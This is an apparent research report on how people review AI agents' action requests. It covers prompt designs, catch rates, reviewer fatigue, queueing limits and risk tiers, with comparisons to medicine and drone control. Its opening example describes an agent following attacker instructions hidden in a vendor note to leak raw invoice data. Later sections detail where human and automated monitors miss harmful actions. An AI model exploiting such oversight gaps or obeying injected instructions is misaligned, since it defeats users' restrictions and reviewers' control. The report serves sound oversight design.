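The study concerns actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains an attacker's instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and then asks to send it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the filename is unremarkable. But sending the file would violate the user's instructions because it contains the raw rows copied several steps earlier.

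The researchers call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself, so an attentive person can catch it from an ordinary prompt. Even software has trouble spotting cumulative violations if it checks one action at a time. The researchers built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file, and it detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without its record of earlier steps, it detected only 16.

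Each volunteer used one type of prompt for 12 decisions, six of them about harmful actions. The last column below shows how many decisions a person reviewing at the median speed could make in an hour without breaks.

| Prompt | What it showed | Median time | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 45.0% | 8.3% | 221 |
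| Exact action | The description and the exact details of the request | 23.4 s | 56.7% | 10.0% | 154 |
| Plain log | The exact action, the user's original instructions and every earlier step in time order | 38.6 s | 67.5% | 12.5% | 93 |
| Consequence | The same facts as the log, arranged around the action's effect | 33.2 s | 75.8% | 14.2% | 108 |

The consequence prompt showed the user's restriction word for word and put the file's history next to the pending request. A statement just above the buttons combined the history and the request. For the invoices, it read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The prompt didn't label this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare the statement with the restriction.

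People caught more harmful actions when they had more information, but they also refused more harmless ones. Signal detection analysis shows that, with the consequence prompt rather than the conventional one, people got better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones (sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and also became more willing to refuse (the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.19).

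The consequence prompt's advantage over the plain log is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people using the consequence prompt approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful actions, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. There is slightly stronger evidence that it saves time, about five seconds per decision with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people caught 23 of 30 with either prompt. They also found both prompts more tiring than the conventional one, rating them 43 and 44 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27.

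### How far the times can be trusted

The biggest problem is that half of the requests were harmful. The share among real prompts is probably tiny, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The sessions were also short, lasting about 20 minutes in total, and 12 decisions at the median speeds would take three to eight minutes. The hourly figures in the table therefore extrapolate from a few minutes of work.

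Another reason they're probably too high is that a few slow decisions usually pull the average time above the median, and the average determines how many decisions a person gets through in an hour.

The volunteers were unpaid, came from social media communities and judged scripted scenarios about email, documents and purchasing. Someone supervising their own agent would already know what they had asked for and might decide faster. But a request to run an unfamiliar script can take much longer than half a minute, because the person has to open and read it.

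The consequence prompt also relied on correct statements, which software would have to produce in practice. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and couldn't reach a verdict on six. With incomplete records of the agent's actions, it detected only 51 of 80 cumulative violations. A person who trusts a confident but mistaken statement may do worse than someone with a plain log, and the researchers say the next study should test this.

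Other experiments recorded shorter times. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* spent an average of 7.9 seconds per prompt when they approved every action themselves. Layman and Roden's volunteers took 16 to 21 seconds per security alarm. About 33 seconds is a reasonable middle figure for a decision that considers the agent's earlier steps.

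### Limits on slides and scans

Some professions limit how much one person may review. In the United States, laboratory staff examine slides of cervical cells for signs of cancer. Federal regulations (eCFR) let one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which works out to just under five minutes per slide at the fastest pace allowed. The limit is proportionally lower for people who screen slides for only part of a day.

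The regulations describe 100 as an absolute maximum and forbid laboratories to treat it as a performance target. A supervisor also sets an individual limit for each person based on their accuracy and reassesses it at least every six months. The supervisor assesses accuracy partly from a second examination of 10% of the cases the person judged negative. An employer could manage people who review agents' actions in the same way, by auditing a sample of the actions they approve and lowering the limit for those who miss too much.

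The right number is still debated. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, proposed a stricter maximum of 80 cervical slides a day in *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026). Limits can rise when software does part of the search. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, American regulators allowed 200 slides a day with one imaging system in 2003 and 170 with another in 2008. *Informatics applied to cytology* explains that people using such systems examine a smaller area of each slide.

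Radiologists take longer still. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* reports a survey of 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% of whom read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, which leaves less than 12 minutes per scan. The paper cites research in which errors rose significantly once radiologists read more than 20 scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis in a day. Many of those surveyed may pass that point in a single shift. The paper also cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of missed findings by 25%.

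If that estimate is right, a radiologist who rushes finds more disease per hour but less per patient. One who misses 20% of findings at a normal pace would miss 25% at double speed, but would read twice as many scans. People reviewing approval prompts face the same trade-off between saving time and catching dangerous actions.

Slides and scans take minutes to read because someone has to search a large image, whereas most approval prompts are a few lines long. The limit of 100 slides therefore can't serve as a limit on approvals, though it's a better guide for requests to run long scripts.

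### Supervising several agents

Running more agents at once doesn't give a person more attention to share among them. Robotics researchers have a measure for this problem. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and on interaction effort, which is roughly how long the person must spend on it each time:

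fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

Suppose an agent works for three minutes between prompts and each decision takes 33.2 seconds. The fan-out is then (180 + 33.2) ÷ 33.2, or about 6.4 agents. If the agent works for only ten seconds between prompts, the fan-out is 1.3, so one person can't keep even two agents busy while making real decisions.

Short runs seem to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. If we assume each step takes five seconds, the fan-out would be about 2.5. Similarly accurate systems can need different amounts of attention. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the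 other's.

Olsen and Goodrich argue that the largest limit on fan-out is probably the time people need to understand a robot's situation after they switch to it. Better robots don't remove this limit. Clicking a button to approve an agent's action takes almost no time, but the person first has to remember what that agent was doing and why. Olsen and Goodrich recommend showing operators information they would otherwise have to remember. The consequence prompt shows the user's instructions and the relevant history, which may be why people decided faster with it than with the log.

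The fan-out formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the person responds as soon as a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting because the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

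In simulations of drone control, time spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. The reduction was still 36% when the drones were highly automated and involved the operator only in exceptional cases. Most of the delay arose because operators didn't realise that a drone needed them. Similar reductions would lower a fan-out of 6.4 agents to between two and four. Agents may lose less time waiting to be noticed, because a prompt is easier to spot than a drone slowly drifting off course, but a person absorbed in other work can still leave an agent waiting.

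### Why a full schedule causes long waits

Human-factors researchers call the share of time an operator is busy *utilisation*. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse above 70%. In a NASA paper, *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) cite evidence that performance also suffers below 40%, when people have too little to do. They caution that the best range may depend heavily on the job. Still, filling every minute of a reviewer's day with prompts is probably a bad plan.

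High utilisation also causes long queues. Saephan and Sadler simulated a remote pilot who makes radio calls on behalf of several air taxis, with each call taking about 14 seconds. With four aircraft, the pilot was busy 28% of the time and the average call waited 5.8 seconds. Busy time rose to 55% and the average wait to 17.5 seconds with eight aircraft, and to 80% and 56.3 seconds with 12. Tripling the number of aircraft from four to 12 made the average wait nearly ten times as long. In one run with 12 aircraft, the pilot had no break for eleven and a half minutes, even though the simulation unrealistically assumed that switching between calls took no time.

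The reason is that requests arrive irregularly. A reviewer with spare time can clear a burst of requests before the next one comes, while a reviewer with almost no spare time is still working on the last burst. In the standard model that Saephan and Sadler used, the average wait is:

average wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × average time per decision

For approval prompts that take an average of 33.2 seconds, it gives these results:

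| Utilisation | Decisions per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 | 33 seconds |
| 70% | 76 | 77 seconds |
| 90% | 98 | 5 minutes |
| 95% | 103 | 10.5 minutes |

Raising utilisation from 70% to 95% yields 36% more decisions but makes each request wait eight times as long. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

The waits also depend on how much decision times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a more general formula to people who check AI output. If every decision took the same time, the waits in the table would be half as long. If most took a few seconds and some took many minutes, the waits could be much longer. A mixture of file edits and unfamiliar scripts could easily produce that pattern.

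In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a backlog makes people check less even if they aren't tired. Time spent on one item delays everything behind it, so careful review causes more delay as the queue grows. The sensible response is to approve more of the safe-looking items unchecked and spend less time on the rest. Some of the errors that get through come back as repair work for the same people, which makes the queue longer.

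Bartolucci and Vivo don't test their theoretical model on real reviewers. They assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the last, and the four prompts fit that pattern. Moving from the conventional prompt to the exact action raised the catch rate by 11.7 percentage points and took 7.1 more seconds. Moving from the exact action to the plain log raised it by another 10.8 points but took another 15.2 seconds. The prompts also differed in what they showed, so time alone doesn't explain the gains.

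An ever-growing backlog is mainly a problem for organisations. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, a developer with three agents never has more than three prompts waiting, and the main drawback is that agents sit idle. But a reviewer who handles requests from a whole company's agents can fall further and further behind.

Several recent papers propose ways to prevent this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) suggests capping total review time, for example at 100 hours a week for a team of examiners, and having everything else wait. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and recording how many actions they approve per hour, how long they look and how many planted errors they catch. When requests exceed the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*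 (2026) proposes that agents sharing one person's attention coordinate their questions centrally, with each question carrying a price for the attention it uses. All three treat attention as a budget, so they require an estimate of how much attention is available.

### How many decisions in a day?

The number of decisions a person has time for is:

decisions per day = attention time × usable share ÷ seconds per decision

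Attention time is the number of seconds per day the person gives to approvals. The usable share is the fraction of that time they spend deciding, after breaks, waiting and switching between tasks. The number of actions one person can meaningfully approve differs greatly between a dedicated reviewer, whose job is to judge agents' actions, and someone who answers prompts while doing other work.

| | Low | Middle | High |
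|---|---|---|---|
| **Seconds per decision** | 60 | 33.2 | 23.4 |
| **Dedicated reviewer** | | | |
| Attention time | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| Usable share | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Decisions per day | 120 | 390 | 862 |
| **Person doing other work** | | | |
| Attention time | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Usable share | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Decisions per day | 6 | 27 | 92 |

The middle and high cases use the measured times for the consequence prompt and the exact-action prompt. The low case allows a minute for requests that need some investigation. The hours and usable shares are assumptions, although the 70% share matches the level above which operators tend to do worse. People doing other work have lower usable shares because they must find their place again after every interruption.

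A person doing other work can therefore meaningfully approve perhaps a few dozen actions a day, and a dedicated reviewer a few hundred. The high estimates are generous, since people whose approval prompt showed the exact action missed 43% of harmful actions.

A few dozen approvals a day are not enough for ordinary agent use under per-action approval, because a single coding session can produce that many prompts. Answering 200 prompts at 33.2 seconds each would take an hour and 50 minutes of decision time, or more than three and a half hours in total if only half of the person's time is usable for decisions.

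Hiring dedicated reviewers would be expensive. If each developer's agents produced 100 prompts a day, one reviewer in the middle case could serve about four developers. The reviewer would also know less than each developer about what that developer had asked for, just as outside security analysts know less than their customer about the network they are investigating.

Declining accuracy may limit a reviewer more than time does. The estimates assume that the reviewer's 390th decision is as good as the first, but Anthropic's testers did much worse late in a session. Suppose a dedicated reviewer started with a catch rate of 75.8%, and after 50 decisions it fell by the same proportion as the testers' rate, which dropped from 17% to 5%. Their average over 390 decisions would be about 29%. Anthropic's figures may exaggerate the effect of earlier prompts, and a reviewer who took proper breaks might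 recover. But if the decline is real, a dedicated reviewer can make far fewer than 390 meaningful decisions a day, however much time they have.

An experiment to find where review quality starts to fall would have to follow people through whole working days and plant harmful actions rarely and at random times.

### How much attention does it take to catch one harmful action?

A person may have time to judge an action and still be wasting it if almost nothing they see is harmful. The average number of decisions needed to catch one harmful action is:

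decisions per harmful action caught = 1 ÷ (base rate × catch rate)

If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, a person with the consequence prompt needs to make about 1,319 decisions to catch one harmful action. This takes about 12 hours, and the person also refuses about 187 harmless actions. The table gives the same calculation for all four prompts, and the last column shows how many harmful actions get through for each one caught.

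| Prompt | Decisions | Hours | Harmless actions refused | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2,222 | 10.1 | 185 | 1.2 |
| Exact action | 1,765 | 11.5 | 176 | 0.8 |
| Plain log | 1,481 | 15.9 | 185 | 0.5 |
| Consequence | 1,319 | 12.2 | 187 | 0.3 |

Someone who makes 27 decisions a day would take 49 working days to make 1,319. In that time they would catch one harmful action and refuse nearly four harmless ones a day, which might lead them to stop checking.

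The conventional prompt takes the least time per harmful action caught because people decide so quickly with it, even though they miss most of the harmful actions. But an agent's user can't make up for a missed action by reviewing other actions. Out of 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, a person with the conventional prompt would catch an average of 4.5 in about 45 hours. With the consequence prompt, they would catch 7.6 in about 92 hours. Each additional catch takes about 15 more hours.

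Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the action would do. At an assumed $100 an hour for a developer's time, catching one harmful action with the consequence prompt costs about $1,200. The 187 mistaken refusals would add roughly $300, at a minute each. That is worth paying to stop an action that would delete a production database, but not one that would create an unwanted file anyone could remove.

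Software can do some of this work without taking a person's time. The researchers also let their monitor block actions by itself while two small open-weight models worked on tasks that contained attacks. With the monitor, the number of runs in which the models carried out forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 each. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds. The monitor also interfered with some legitimate work, and the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other, out of 120 each.

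The 12-hour figure is probably too low for a human reviewer, because it combines a base rate of 1 harmful action in 1,000 with a catch rate measured when half of the actions were harmful. Real users also refuse less often than the volunteers in that test, who refused 14% of harmless actions with the consequence prompt. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of all prompts.

Fleck and Mitroff's experiment offers a rough correction. When targets became rare, the criterion rose by about 0.78 while sensitivity stayed the same. If reviewers with the consequence prompt shifted by the same amount, their catch rate would fall from 75.8% to about 47%, and their false refusal rate would fall from 14.2% to about 3%. They would then spend about 20 hours and refuse 68 harmless actions for each harmful action they caught. Searching pictures for tools is quite different from judging an agent's request, so the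 real shift could be larger or smaller, though the resulting refusal rate is close to that of Claude Code users.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were for the consequence prompt.

| Assumption | Decisions per harmful action caught | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 1 in 1,000 harmful, 75.8% caught, 33.2 seconds each | 1,319 | 12 |
| 60 seconds per decision | 1,319 | 22 |
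| Catch rate of 47%, adjusted for rare targets | 2,130 | 20 |
| Catch rate of 13.6%, as among Anthropic's testers | 7,353 | 68 |
| 1 in 100 actions harmful | 132 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 actions harmful | 13,187 | 122 |

The base rate has the largest effect on how much review each catch takes, and it's the figure researchers know least about. It doesn't directly affect how many decisions fit into a day. For a person doing other work, that number depends most on how long they are willing to spend on prompts, which accounts for a factor of four between the low and high cases. Seconds per decision account for a factor of about 2.6, and the usable share for a factor of 1.5.

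Faster prompts therefore have limited benefit. Even if a redesign halved the decision time without lowering the catch rate, a person would still spend about six hours on each harmful action caught. Raising the share of harmful actions among the prompts from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would cut the time to little more than an hour, even without faster decisions.

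## Does asking only about risky actions help?

Risk tiers are the most direct way to raise the share of harmful actions among the prompts. A risk tier is a group of actions with similar potential for harm. The software either runs all the actions in a tier, asks a person about each one, or blocks them all. The person sees fewer prompts, but nobody checks the actions in the lowest tier before they run.

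### How to sort an action

Most schemes start with whether someone can undo the action. *CASEL* (2026) separates read-only actions from those the agent can reverse, those someone can compensate for, and irreversible ones. A refund compensates for a purchase without erasing it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces this kind of classification to database research from the 1980s. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) uses five classes, R0 to R4, and by default sends actions in R2 and above to a person for approval. An action's class depends on what recovery the user's system provides, so deleting a file may be reversible only if the machine has backups.

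The size of the possible harm matters too. *CASEL* rates a tool's severity by whether it can change data, what privileges it has, how sensitive the data are and whether it moves money, then adjusts for the number of records or the amount of money. Another common criterion is whether the action affects anything outside the user's own environment. Mistakes there can be harder to fix than a broken test copy, since an email can't be taken back once a customer has read it.

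*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) combines these criteria in three tiers for agents that use websites. Typing a review without submitting it is safe, adding an item to a shopping cart is low-risk, and posting a public review is high-risk. Users choose whether the agent stops at low-risk actions or only at high-risk ones.

Here is how six actions might come out:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Possible harm | Effect outside the user's environment | Tier |
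|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a generated thumbnail to the Trash | Yes, for 30 days | Trivial | None | Run |
| Delete a project's downloaded packages | Yes, by downloading them again | A short delay | None | Run |
| Discard code changes that exist nowhere else | No | Days of lost work | None | Ask |
| Order a $400 monitor | Partly, by returning it | Moderate | A payment to a shop | Ask |
| Email a customer | No | Depends on the content | The customer reads it | Ask |
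| Send stored passwords to an unknown website | No | Severe | A stranger gets access | Block |

The thumbnail example comes from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which contrasts it with permanently deleting the same file. A command's wording can be a poor guide to its tier. `rm -rf node_modules`, which deletes downloaded packages, looks much like a command that wipes a disk. Blocking suits actions that almost no legitimate task requires, because a prompt would only give the user a chance to approve one by mistake.

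These criteria barely reflect whether the user wanted the action. In one of Pochampally's examples, an agent moves a meeting. The user asked for the move in one version and only for a list of calendar conflicts in the other, but the edit is equally easy to undo in both. Across 12 such pairs, three computer-science students voted to let the agent act 81% of the time when the user had requested the action, and 53% of the time when the request was narrower. Tiers based only on consequences would therefore let some actions that go beyond the user's request run without a prompt. *Can You Undo It?* accordingly treats reversibility as an addition to checks on severity and authorisation.

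### Why asking about everything can catch less

In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), the independent researcher Emre Turan models a filter that passes risky actions to a reviewer who tires. The filter gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, runs everything below a threshold and escalates the rest, meaning that it passes them to a person. The reviewer's reliability, or chance of catching a dangerous action, is:

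r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, C is the reviewer's capacity and r_min is the lowest possible reliability. With C = 25, a slope of 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, to 0.5 at 50 reviews and 0.2 from 65 onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the filter runs it without asking or because the reviewer approves it. If *g* is the share of dangerous actions that the filter runs, and *m* is the share of the others that the reviewer approves, then:

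share that gets through = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *m*

A lower threshold reduces *g* but gives the reviewer more to do, which raises *m*. The next table applies Turan's reviewer to a day with 200 actions. The figures for the filter are invented, and the dangerous actions arrive at random times.

| Share escalated | Prompts | Dangerous actions run without a prompt (*g*) | Escalated dangerous actions approved (*m*) | Total that get through |
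|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| 10% | 20 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 25% | 50 | 15% | 12% | 25% |
| 50% | 100 | 5% | 44% | 46% |
| 100% | 200 | 0% | 62% | 62% |

The total is U-shaped. With few prompts, the filter causes all the misses, and with 200 prompts the reviewer does.

Turan's own simulation uses 125 coding-agent actions, scored by fixed rules and a language model. It charges 1 for asking about a safe action, 5 for running an action that needed approval and 50 for running one that the system should have blocked. At those prices, asking is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 2% chance that an action belongs in the blocked class. The filter could rarely be that sure about hard cases, so the cheapest policy with an ideal reviewer was to escalate almost everything. Fatigue changes the answer:

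| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer sees everything.

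Turan assumed the shape and numbers of the fatigue curve rather than measuring them, and the U-shape follows from those assumptions. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with human reviewers to measure the real curve.

The 64% escalation rate isn't a good target for other systems either, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases. Of the 125 actions, 83 (66%) counted as dangerous, so a good filter had to escalate about that many. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the best share would probably be much lower. The reviewer in the model also tires with the number of reviews, not the percentage. Escalating 64% of 125 actions means 80 reviews, but 64% of 1,000 means 640, almost all of them after reliability has reached its lowest level. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an escalation percentage doesn't define a policy without the expected number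 of cases for people to review.

### How quickly do reviewers tire?

The model builds on learning to defer, a field of machine learning in which a system learns when to decide a case itself and when to pass it to a human expert. Much of the early work assumed that the expert was always available and performed equally well all day.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) dropped the first assumption. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine synthetic analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The simulation limited the analysts' time but did not model fatigue.

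In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) let the expert's performance change with workload. The simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines, slowly at first, then faster, before levelling off. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases the expert has handled and takes this pattern into account when deciding whether to give the expert the next one. It classified images more accurately than four earlier methods. However, when the simulated experts barely tired, dividing the work between a person and the AI had no advantage over leaving it all to one of them.

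The case for asking less often therefore depends partly on how quickly real people tire, and the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, a relative drop of 15%. Turan's reviewer loses 80% of their reliability within 65 reviews. Anthropic's testers were closer to Turan's reviewer, refusing dangerous commands about 70% less often after 50 or more prompts than early in the session.

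The difference changes the result. Suppose the reviewer in the 200-action example lost only 15% of their reliability over the first 100 reviews and none after that. Asking about everything would then let through about 11% of dangerous actions, compared with 12% when asking about half and 18% when asking about a quarter. The U-shape would disappear, and the reviewer would miss fewer dangerous actions with more prompts. Risk tiers would still save time, since 50 prompts at 33.2 seconds each take 28 minutes and 200 take an hour and 50 minutes.

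Turan's other generous assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action. If the reviewer started with a catch rate of 17%, like Anthropic's testers, and then tired in the same proportions as Turan's reviewer, asking about a quarter of the actions would still work best in the example. But it would catch only about 13% of the dangerous ones, roughly double the 6% caught when asking about everything.

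Asking only about risky actions may also help reviewers miss fewer dangerous ones, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In the example, a quarter of the actions contains 85% of the dangerous ones, so dangerous actions are 3.4 times as common among the prompts as among all actions. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful and the catch rate stays the same, the time needed to catch one falls from about 12 hours to less than four. Another reason to avoid needless prompts is that attackers can exploit a tired reviewer.

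### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals have tried tiers with real people. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two academic medical centres over a year. Both centres used the same service to check for drug interactions, but only one tiered its alerts. It displayed them differently according to severity and used a hard stop, which blocks the order, for the most severe.

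| Alerts that doctors accepted | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure attention, because doctors couldn't override a hard stop. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, since doctors at both hospitals could override them. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide about the study, says acceptance was higher with tiers because doctors were interrupted less and so had less alert fatigue. That is plausible, but the study compared only two hospitals, whose doctors and patients may have differed in other ways. Accepting an alert is also not always the right decision.

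Even without tiers, doctors accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones, so they were doing some sorting themselves. With tiers, they still overrode 71% of the moderately severe alerts.

A serious-sounding label doesn't secure attention by itself. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports many overrides of "very severe" alerts. Half of those alerts came from one drug combination, and an "ask" tier for agents could fail the same way if one routine command triggered most of its prompts.

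#### A hard stop that worked too well

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger measure in a randomised trial published in 2010. They wanted to discourage clinicians from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, nearly 2,000 clinicians received either the usual pharmacist intervention or a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician confirmed, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

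Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, to 57.2% of the nearly hard stops and 13.5% of the alerts in the comparison group. This shows that a difficult override can change what people do. It is better evidence than the study of password overrides at Hokkaido University Hospital, which had no comparison group.

The university's ethics board nevertheless ended the trial after six months, because four patients had not received a drug when they needed it. None came to harm, but International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. The nearly hard stop appeared 194 times, and clinicians held back about 85 more orders than they would have at the comparison group's rate. That is roughly one known treatment delay for every 21 additional orders held back.

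Some patients need both drugs. Penn Medicine says the combination can be right for patients with HIV, for example. After the trial, a pharmacist phoned about each order for the combination, and about 300 patients a year still received it at two of the university's hospitals. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that it would be unethical to use the old method on a comparison group.

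Most alerts seem to improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found a benefit in almost all of them and mentions Strom's trial as an exception because of the delays. For agents, a block is safest when it has few legitimate exceptions. A rule against sending passwords to unknown websites should rarely interfere with legitimate work. A rule against changing a live website would prevent some accidents but could stop an agent from fixing the site during an outage.

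### When the same action is safe or dangerous

Tiers usually classify types of action, but the risk often depends on the situation. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, but the action breaks company policy in only one. In a case from a real marketing agent, uploading a campaign draft to an outside platform was routine until the draft contained internal pricing information. A model given only the final action and the policy detected 9% of the violations. When it was also given the earlier steps and worked out their combined effect, it detected 96% and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless versions.

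This objection is strong against a fixed list of risky commands but weaker against tiers in general, because a tier can depend on what has already happened. For example, an agent could send files freely until it reads confidential data, and then have to ask before sending anything outside the company. This also helps with the cumulative violations that people often missed when they saw only a short description of the request. But the software has to keep accurate records of the earlier steps.

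### When people disagree about risk

Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than expected by chance. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Personas with instructions to differ will disagree, so this kappa is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would agree.

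Real people don't do much better without clear rules. The three students in Pochampally's study all gave the same answer in only 79 of 156 scenarios. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same written guide to mark where someone should interrupt an agent. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 of its 56 actions, and no action was on all three lists.

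Professional risk ratings can differ just as widely. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* checked the same 130 prescriptions against several drug databases. One rated 343 interactions as major, and another only 64. If a hospital switched between these two databases, the number of interactions rated major could change about fivefold, even with the same patients.

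Training and precise definitions seem to help people label risk consistently. The experts who labelled harmful steps for *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.82 after training with detailed guidelines. The two people who labelled Cong and colleagues' tasks had written policies to apply and reached 0.90. Spotting a breach of a stated policy is easier than deciding how much risk is acceptable, so these figures don't contradict the others. They suggest that an organisation can get consistent tiers by writing its rules down, even if another organisation would choose different rules.

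People can also reasonably disagree about which actions need approval. A hobbyist may let an agent rewrite code in a weekend project without asking, while a bank would want to review the same kind of edit to its payment system. Both can use the same risk ratings but set different thresholds for when the agent must ask.

### When a harmful action lands in the safe tier

The most serious objection is that a person can't catch an action they never see. The overall catch rate is:

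overall catch rate = share of harmful actions escalated × reviewer's catch rate

Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that leading general-purpose models recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk web actions. Even a perfect reviewer who saw only the actions such a model escalated would have missed over 40% of the high-risk ones. A small, specially trained model recognised 76%. Those models are now old, but any sorting method will make some mistakes.

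Tiers can still catch more harmful actions than asking about everything if they make the reviewer attentive enough. In the earlier estimates for the consequence prompt, the catch rate was 75.8% when harmful actions were common and about 47% after a rough correction for rarity. If tiers could raise a reviewer's catch rate from 47% to 75.8%, the sorting would have to escalate at least 62% of harmful actions (47 ÷ 75.8) to match asking about everything. In practice it would have to escalate more, because harmful actions made up half of the actions in that experiment and would be far rarer among the prompts here.

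Limiting the lowest tier to small, reversible actions provides some protection, because a mistake in judging what the user wanted then does limited damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends asking people to review actions that are new or that the system is unsure about, as well as those with serious or irreversible effects. But reversibility protects the user only if the backups work and somebody notices the mistake in time. The protection is also lost if an irreversible action is classified as reversible.

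Someone therefore has to check what is running without a prompt. Random audits can find common errors but are slow to find rare ones. If 1 in 10,000 actions in the lowest tier were harmful, an auditor would need to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. A much quicker test would be to give the sorting system many actions known to be harmful and count how many it lets run. Unlike planted prompts for human reviewers, these tests take almost none of the reviewers' attention, so an organisation could repeat them whenever it changes the rules, the agent or its tools.

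## Who should decide which actions reach a person?

Risk tiers help only if the actions are sorted well. Users can sort them in advance by writing standing rules. A sandbox sorts them by confining the agent to a limited space, so that a prompt appears only when an action would leave it. An automated reviewer is a model that judges each proposed action in the user's place. Many products now combine all three, and the results depend heavily on how much each one decides.

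### When people write their own rules

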